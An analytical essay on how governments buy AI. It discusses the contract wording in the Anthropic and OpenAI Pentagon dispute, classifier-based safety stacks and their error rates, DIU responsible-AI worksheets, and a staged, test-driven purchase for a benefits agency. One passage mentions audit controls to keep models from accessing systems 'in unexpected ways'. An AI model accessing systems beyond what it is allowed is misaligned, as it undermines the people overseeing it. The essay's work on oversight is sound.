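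On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had let the Pentagon act without any prior process and despite clear evidence of retaliation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's debates point to different threats from the ones the majority found in a dictionary. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

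A rehearing may come too late to have much effect on the Pentagon's choice of vendor. In September, the department's chief technology officer said it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Neither ruling would require the department to return to them, since Lin also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier.

### What OpenAI's wording forbids

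OpenAI has not published its full agreement, but the wording it disclosed allows any lawful use and refers to existing rules on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence oversight. The amendments added that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The added sentence names three of those laws: the Fourth Amendment (which bars unreasonable searches), the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA).

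In a ban on domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban agrees with the law, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids. Suppose a Pentagon office buys location records for a million American phones and asks the model who attended a protest. Its lawyers have concluded that buying the records requires no warrant. On the first reading, the contract forbids the request. On the second, it allows the request as long as the lawyers are right, and the government is usually the only one judging whether they are at the time.

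Tillipman thinks the second reading fits the agreement's structure better, because the agreement defines its limits by reference to laws and policies that the government interprets. OpenAI could reasonably reply that courts generally try to give every clause some effect, and that a ban on illegal surveillance would add almost nothing to a contract that already permits only lawful uses. But a company should not need that argument to establish the main promise in its agreement.

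OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". That could stop the Pentagon from loosening the limit by rewriting its own policies. The wording gives less protection if government lawyers change how they interpret the existing text.

The word "intentionally" creates a separate problem. Suppose an analyst asks the system to summarise 50,000 messages from a foreign smuggling network, and the summary includes a profile of a shop owner in Texas. Nobody meant to investigate the shop owner, so the first summary probably complies. If the analyst repeats the request every week, knowing it will produce more such profiles, the parties could disagree about whether the surveillance has become intentional. The disclosed sentence does not define "domestic surveillance" or specify whose use it covers, though other parts of the agreement may.

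A clause without these gaps might read:

> The Department, and anyone using the system on its behalf, shall not use the system to find, track or profile a person in the United States unless a court has approved surveillance of that person. This applies even where the law would not require a court's approval. If other work produces such a profile, the software shall withhold it from the user, record the event and notify the Department's inspector general within 24 hours.

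The Pentagon would seriously object to this version because it would bar some lawful searches, and a withheld profile might be the one that reveals an attack. But the disagreement would then be about how much surveillance to allow, and two reviewers with access to the records could usually agree on whether a breach had occurred.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. If the contract includes that promise, it is easier to enforce than the sentence on surveillance because it depends on who logs in rather than what they intend.

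### Remedies after the use and safeguards during it

Even a well-drafted limit may do little for the person under surveillance. If an analyst breaks it, the vendor has to find out before it can enforce the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov. The software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the safeguard could not block anything. Even if a vendor found out and won a contract dispute, the payment would go to the vendor, and the government would still have its profile of the person.

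Ending the contract is not much better, since it comes after the misuse and takes the model away from people who use it for harmless work. The California court called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. This helped Anthropic in court because it meant the company could not switch Claude off in a battle. It also meant that Anthropic's two limits depended almost entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word.

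OpenAI's main answer is what it calls its safety stack. It says it provides the model only through the cloud, controls access and monitoring, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It can also run and update classifiers, programs that check requests or answers for forbidden content. Such a system can stop a use before harm occurs. It also gives OpenAI some of the continuing control that the Pentagon, in its memo, had feared Anthropic might have. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was writing about a rival that had just won the Pentagon's business.

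A contract can also undermine a technical safeguard. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, OpenAI might breach the "any lawful use" term, and the disclosed wording does not establish whether the safeguard or the term prevails. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect the term to prevail. Altman told employees that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

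A presidential memo in June 2026 strengthened the government's position. According to Constantin, it bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. This sensibly protects against unexpected changes, much like the benefits agency's rule that no new version goes live until it passes the acceptance tests. But a stricter classifier might count as degrading the model, and OpenAI would then need the Pentagon's approval to tighten limits on how the Pentagon uses it.

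Classifiers also make mistakes. Suppose users send a million requests a month and 100 of them are forbidden surveillance. A classifier that catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 of the rest would stop about 1,000 legitimate requests. More than nine in ten of its blocks would be wrong, for the same reason that most of Michigan's fraud findings could be wrong. The harm from a wrong block ranges from a few minutes' delay for a supply report to possible deaths for a missile warning.

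A classifier also can't determine from a name whether a court has approved a search. Automatic blocking therefore works best for requests that can be recognised from their content alone, such as a request for instructions for making a nerve agent. Where a limit depends on legal authority, the software could require a warrant number and keep a record for an inspector, much as the benefits agency's payment system requires a named caseworker's approval.

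### Officials, vendors or legislators

The case for letting officials decide starts with their accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The appeals court's majority likewise wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

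A practical argument against vendor control is that a force buying from five vendors could have to fight under five sets of private rules, each of which might change before the next operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

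This argument gives the Pentagon a strong reason to reject a vendor's terms and buy elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to punish the vendor, which had offered to help with the move to another supplier. The argument also depends on "lawful" being a firm limit. Officials often decide in secret what is lawful, and the people affected may never learn of the decision, so voters can't easily hold anyone responsible for it.

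Vendors have the strongest case for limiting use when the limit reflects what the product can do. A crane manufacturer that knows its crane fails above ten tonnes should say so, and a buyer should listen even if lifting twelve is legal. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. The dispute over autonomous weapons is therefore partly about evidence. The two sides could have agreed on a maximum failure rate and a test to measure it, then removed the limit for any later model that passed.

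The argument is weaker for mass surveillance, where part of the worry is that the model would do the job well. An AI company has no special knowledge of how much surveillance a democracy should allow. It can still refuse to take part, as businesses generally can, but its refusal protects Americans only if its competitors also refuse. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other vendors had never raised such concerns. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

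Tillipman concludes that these questions belong with Congress and the courts. A statute would bind every vendor and every administration until Congress changed it, and legislators would have to debate it in public. Companies would also not have to risk billions of dollars in revenue to keep a safeguard, as Anthropic says it did. Anthropic argues that existing law was not written for AI surveillance, but that is a better reason to change the law than to leave the matter to a usage policy.

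So far Congress has mostly asked for information. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of any change to its directive on autonomous weapons, and must report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These requirements leave the content of the directive to the Pentagon. European legislators have left a similar gap because, as Constantin notes, the EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. A European company that refused a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract.

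Legislation is slow, and a legislature knows less than a vendor about how a particular model fails. These limits matter more for weapons than for surveillance. Congress could decide now whether officials need a court's approval before they use AI to profile Americans, and the answer would not depend on the model. For weapons, a failure rate written into the statute for the models of 2026 might soon be too lenient, so Congress could instead require a published test method and an independent tester.

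## Can the two ways of buying be combined?

Until legislators set such limits, buyers have to write them into contracts. They can require a few safety properties in advance and let vendors propose the rest of the product.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, shows why combining the two approaches is appealing. When an agency directs the purchase, it can get contract terms that reflect its needs, but the process is slow. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said an ordinary contract can take two years to award. When vendors lead, agencies can get new features sooner, but agencies that leave AI terms out of the contract run a greater risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability.

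### A staged purchase for the benefits agency

Suppose the benefits agency has $4 million to spend and buys its system in five stages. The costs below are invented, based on staff time at $50 an hour, outside testers at $150 an hour, and two model updates a year from the vendor.

| Stage | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open call with a short mandatory list | 300 staff hours: $15,000 | The list grows until it describes one product |
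| Trial of three products | $40,000 to each vendor and 500 staff hours: $145,000 | The best score is partly luck |
| Putting vendors' claims in the contract | 200 staff hours: $10,000, and perhaps a higher price | Vendors make vaguer claims |
| Acceptance test | 1,000 caseworker hours and a 200-hour attack: $80,000 | Staff already depend on the product |
| Retesting after each update | 1,000 caseworker hours and a 50-hour attack each time: $115,000 a year | Updates arrive faster than the agency can test them |

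The first year costs $365,000, or about 9 percent of the contract. The caseworkers' time matters more than the money, because they could have read about 9,000 claims in the 3,000 hours they spend on the last two stages. An agency with a nine-week backlog will be tempted to skip those stages.

**The open call.** The agency describes its problem in a paragraph, as the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) does, and adds a list:

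> We will consider any kind of product. To win a contract, a vendor must accept four terms. No payment shall stop until a caseworker approves the stop. The system shall flag no more than 1 in 100 honest claims. It shall not use ethnicity as a ground for a flag, even if a user instructs it to. The agency may test every version before staff use it.

The list doesn't specify a type of model or require the product to look for fraud. A vendor could propose a tool that only checks whether claimants have sent the right documents, which might shorten the queue with much less risk.

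The agency should score everything else rather than add it to the list. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) recommends this for weapons. Compliance with the laws of war would be a condition of entry, while qualities such as explainability would earn a bidder extra points. A company that had invested in better explanations would have an advantage, but others could still compete.

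In the trial, each of the three vendors runs its product on 1,000 past claims that the agency knows to be honest. GAO notes that, under White House guidance, vendors should not have access to an agency's test data. Preventing access is difficult if the product runs on the vendor's servers. The agency should remove names where it can, forbid the vendor to keep the claims, and never reuse them for a test that matters.

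Choosing the best of several scores also favours products that scored well by luck. Suppose all three have a true error rate of 1.2 in 100, slightly over the limit. Each has about a 35 percent chance of making ten or fewer errors on 1,000 claims. If their errors are independent, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one of them appears to meet the limit. The acceptance test therefore needs fresh claims and a sample large enough that such a product would almost certainly fail.

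The agency then needs another company to buy from. DIU treats a company's pitch as valid for 180 days, and the benefits agency could similarly require the runner-up to keep its offer open until the winner passes. Keeping the offer open would cost the runner-up money, so the agency may have to pay for it.

**The vendor's claims.** The agency tells vendors in the call that it will attach their performance claims to the contract as warranties. A vendor that advertises 1 wrong flag in 200 must then meet that figure, even though the mandatory limit is 1 in 100. If its true rate is 1 in 150 and it owes $400 for each extra wrong flag, it pays about $67,000 for every 100,000 honest claims it screens.

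Some vendors will respond by claiming less. The agency should let them withdraw a claim before signing, since it is useful to know which advertised claims a vendor won't guarantee. But it should not drop the mandatory limit in exchange for an impressive claim about something else.

**Acceptance.** The main danger is a partial launch. Under the Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026), officials can declare one useful part of a prototype successful and move it into production while other parts are unfinished. This gets good technology to users sooner, but a benefits agency that copied the rule could start using automatic flags before the vendor had finished building the approval step. The agency should require each part to meet all the mandatory terms that apply to it before it goes live.

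The agency already requires each new version to pass before it goes live, but it also needs to retest when the use changes. DIU's prototypes can take on new purposes, including for other parts of the government, if both sides agree. A product that passed the benefits agency's tests on housing claims might do much worse on disability claims, even with an identical model.

Buyers can also face pressure to update quickly. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement" that the Pentagon adopted in January 2026 to keep its models close to the latest commercial releases. A buyer under such a rule must prepare its test claims before the new model comes out, or it will have to choose between meeting the deadline and running the test.

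### What federal agencies have tried

No public study compares this kind of staged purchase with either approach alone, and GAO concluded that it was too soon to tell which ways of buying AI work best. However, several of GAO's cases include parts of this staged design.

Maven, a military system that picks out possible targets in imagery for people to assess, came closest to combining the two. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements to get it quickly. Officials then found they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries the project needed, so they began adding performance requirements to later contracts. They also gave small contracts to several vendors and tested the products before making larger commitments. GSA likewise ran reliability tests on several AI products before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies.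 These accounts come from the officials who ran the projects, and GAO did not measure whether the systems became safer.

The experience of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) shows the risk of leaving testing until later. To meet a deadline, FEMA used an existing contract to order a tool to help communities write disaster plans. The contract did not let FEMA require testing after award. FEMA later retired the tool.

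A trial can also succeed by ending a project. The VA tried software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, but dropped it in January 2023, before full use, because officials decided it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. They did not record what they had learned, although the VA had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. None of the four agencies required staff to collect such lessons, and all four agreed to change this.

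### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

DIU made the most deliberate attempt to add safety to capability-push buying. In November 2021, after 18 months of work, it published responsible AI guidelines to bring the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI into projects that use commercial technology (Vergun, *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*). The guidelines are questions in three worksheets, for planning, development and deployment. The vendor still chooses the solution, but vendors and officials have to describe, for example, who the system could harm, how they will measure its performance and what they will do about errors.

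According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, 11 vendors tried the guidelines in 2022. Each worksheet took roughly two to six hours, or longer for risky projects. Some vendors at first sent answers too short to assess. One did not want to explain how it checked for bias because it feared revealing its algorithm. DIU resolved this by promising confidentiality and asking for a description of the vendor's measures instead of its source code.

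According to the review, companies with a good grasp of responsible AI also tended to perform better overall. That would be a helpful sign for buyers, but it is an impression from a few projects, formed by the officials who ran the process.

The worksheets disclose issues but set no limits on how well the system must perform. DIU wrote that a successful process means only that the parties have raised and documented the issues, not that anyone has resolved them. A contract can require a vendor to follow the guidelines, but the usual proof of compliance is a completed worksheet that DIU has accepted. A vendor whose system wrongly flags 1 claim in 10 could report that honestly and still comply fully.

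DIU had a good reason for this. It wanted vendors to be able to admit weaknesses "without fear of legal or contractual downside". The benefits agency's warranties have the opposite effect, because they give a vendor a reason to keep quiet about anything that might later count as a breach. The agency can get most of both benefits by treating the two kinds of statement differently:

> The vendor warrants every performance figure in its proposal. A weakness that the vendor discloses before award is not a breach of warranty. The parties shall agree in writing how caseworkers will handle the claims that the weakness affects.

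If the vendor admits that its system misreads handwritten forms, caseworkers can process those forms instead. The agency has a stronger case against a vendor that hides the problem. The mandatory terms apply either way, so disclosing the problem doesn't exempt the vendor from the error limit.

It is unclear whether DIU still uses the worksheets. They influenced a toolkit that the whole Pentagon received in 2023 (ExecutiveGov, 2023). But DIU's current general solicitation, from March 2026, does not mention the guidelines, and its evaluation criteria and proposal instructions include nothing about responsible AI. Individual calls and agreements could still include the guidelines.

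Guidance like this is also easy to set aside. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the Pentagon's AI strategy created a board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery. An official might waive a worksheet without consulting the vendor. A term in a signed contract at least gives the buyer a right that lasts until someone with authority decides to give it up.

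### What defence guidance leaves to the buyer

A buyer might take its mandatory list from existing rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) tests how far the Pentagon's rules for buying software would help. Lugo and Davis traced a hypothetical programme that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets through the planning documents that the rules require. They did the same for an ordinary flight-planning program, to separate problems specific to AI from general ones.

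| Subject | Guidance for the AI programme | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI guidance is in separate documents |
| Data | Partial | Standards for the origin and labelling of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data and model |
| Changes after launch | Partial | Thresholds for detecting drift and retraining |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review that checks it |

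The ordinary rules were generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting system, officials could usually find something relevant, but often found no instruction on what to write in the plan. On model drift, Lugo and Davis conclude that "the government must already know to ask". They propose a separate track for AI within the software rules, with required content for each planning document.

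One person made all the ratings, the programme was hypothetical, and the study stops before development begins, so it shows gaps in written guidance but not what real contracts contain. Still, the gaps match the benefits agency's mandatory list fairly well. The Pentagon's rules would lead the agency to test its system, but the agency would have to think of the approval step and the retesting trigger itself.

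### Evidence that one buyer cannot produce

The benefits agency can count wrong flags on its own claims, but it can't easily find out whether the company behind the underlying model would notice if the model started to misbehave. Outside auditors might help with this.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX set dates for carrying out a White House accord they had signed in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

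The audits may also cover little that a benefits agency needs. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That matters for a system connected to payment records, but it says nothing about honest claimants. The agency could at least turn the pledge into something it can enforce:

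> The vendor shall give the agency the latest outside safety audit of the underlying model before award, and each later audit within 30 days of its completion. Each audit shall state which versions the auditor tested and which faults it found.

A company that resells someone else's model may be unable to promise this. If so, the agency knows before it signs that it will have no such evidence.

Buyers also have to decide whose results to believe. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the government's own testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed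 an industry body that would test models before release (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*), but the companies would then have a stake in the body that examines them. A buyer can rely less on an evaluator's reputation if the evaluator publishes its method and lets others repeat the test.

Shared tests can also give small agencies enough cases to check a low error limit. Ten county agencies with 300 urgent claims each could together run 3,000 trials, about the number needed to check a limit of 1 error in 1,000. They would all have to use the same version and settings, and a county with unusual claims could still have a much higher error rate than the average.

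The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are trying to build something similar. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes a DIU call from March for software to test any vendor's AI against criteria the government sets, across many programmes. The software would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, and bidders had to explain how they would stop companies from gaming the tests. The open call leaves the tool's design to the bidders and the pass criteria to the government. A benefits agency could divide the work in the same way.

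Lists of approved suppliers save the most time, but every buyer who uses a list's terms gets the same gaps in them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 percent of provisions were boilerplate, while only 2.4 percent addressed fairness and accountability. When states join a contract that another state negotiated, they get the same mix of provisions, though they would also get any good safety clause it contained. An approved list would be more useful if it covered particular versions and uses of a system instead of whole companies, and if every buyer could add its own acceptance test.

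### Would a mandatory list shut out new firms?

A small company may have an excellent product but no compliance department, so each extra condition costs it proportionally more than it costs Google. Open competitions attracted useful newcomers to the US Air Force. If the benefits agency demanded three years of audit reports, it would probably exclude most such newcomers.

Agencies can keep new and small firms in the competition by asking for results instead of paperwork. A new firm can pass a test on 1,000 claims as easily as an old one, and the agency pays it $40,000 for its time. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) estimates that three worksheets would take most vendors 6 to 18 hours. Speed also helps small firms get through the process, and DIU says its open calls often lead to awards within 60 to 90 days.

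The term requiring each version to be tested is harder to defend on these grounds. Many new firms rent a model from a large developer, which may replace it at any time. The agency could accept such a firm if its software stops and sends claims to caseworkers whenever the model changes without approval. A firm that can't detect the change should not win the contract, however innovative it is, because nobody could hold it to its error rate.

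### Who would write and run the tests?

Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had too little access to technical experts. In a case similar to the benefits agency's, VA officials buying an AI system to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked that expertise. DIU had more help than most buyers. A programme manager, a technical expert and a dedicated responsible AI team supported each project, but DIU still called the demand on staff considerable.

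The benefits agency already has caseworkers who can tell an honest claim from a fraudulent one better than any data scientist. It still needs a statistician for a few weeks to design the tests, an engineer to run them and a lawyer who understands software licences. Several agencies could share those people and the test design, but each would have to supply its own claims.

Money for later tests is easier to lose. Defense Innovation Unit staff found that military customers rarely set aside funds to monitor a model after deployment and often relied on vendors to monitor themselves. The benefits agency should therefore budget the $115,000 a year before it signs. If it can't find that money, it should buy something that needs less testing, such as the tool that checks for missing documents.

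### What leverage does one buyer have?

A developer with hundreds of millions of users will not retrain its model for one benefits agency. Even the federal government's purchases are spread across many separate contracts. Brookings (2026) counted 1,743 new federal contracts that mentioned AI between September 2023 and March 2026, compared with 489 in the previous roughly 20 months. Each contract can have different terms, so the growing total doesn't give any single agency much bargaining power.

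Buyers could gain some influence over manufacturers by agreeing on terms. The Lieber Institute argues that if several large military buyers used similar criteria, manufacturers would design their whole product range to meet them. This seems plausible for weapons, which have few buyers, but it is less likely for chatbots because governments are a small part of that market.

However, three of the agency's four mandatory terms do not require the developer to change its model. The approval step is ordinary software in the payment system. The agency can run its own tests on each version, as long as someone tells it when the version changes. It can meet the error limit by choosing a better product or by raising the score at which the system flags a claim. The fourth term, the limit on using ethnicity, may depend on how the developer trained the model, though the agency can withhold some of the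 data.

The agency's leverage is also greatest during the trial, when three vendors want the contract and caseworkers still process every claim. The Army used such leverage when it rejected a vendor's proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for an AI targeting system and began looking for cheaper terms. The fees would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet. If all three vendors refuse the mandatory list, the benefits agency can likewise reject their proposals and look for better terms, and its claimants will be no worse off than before the call.
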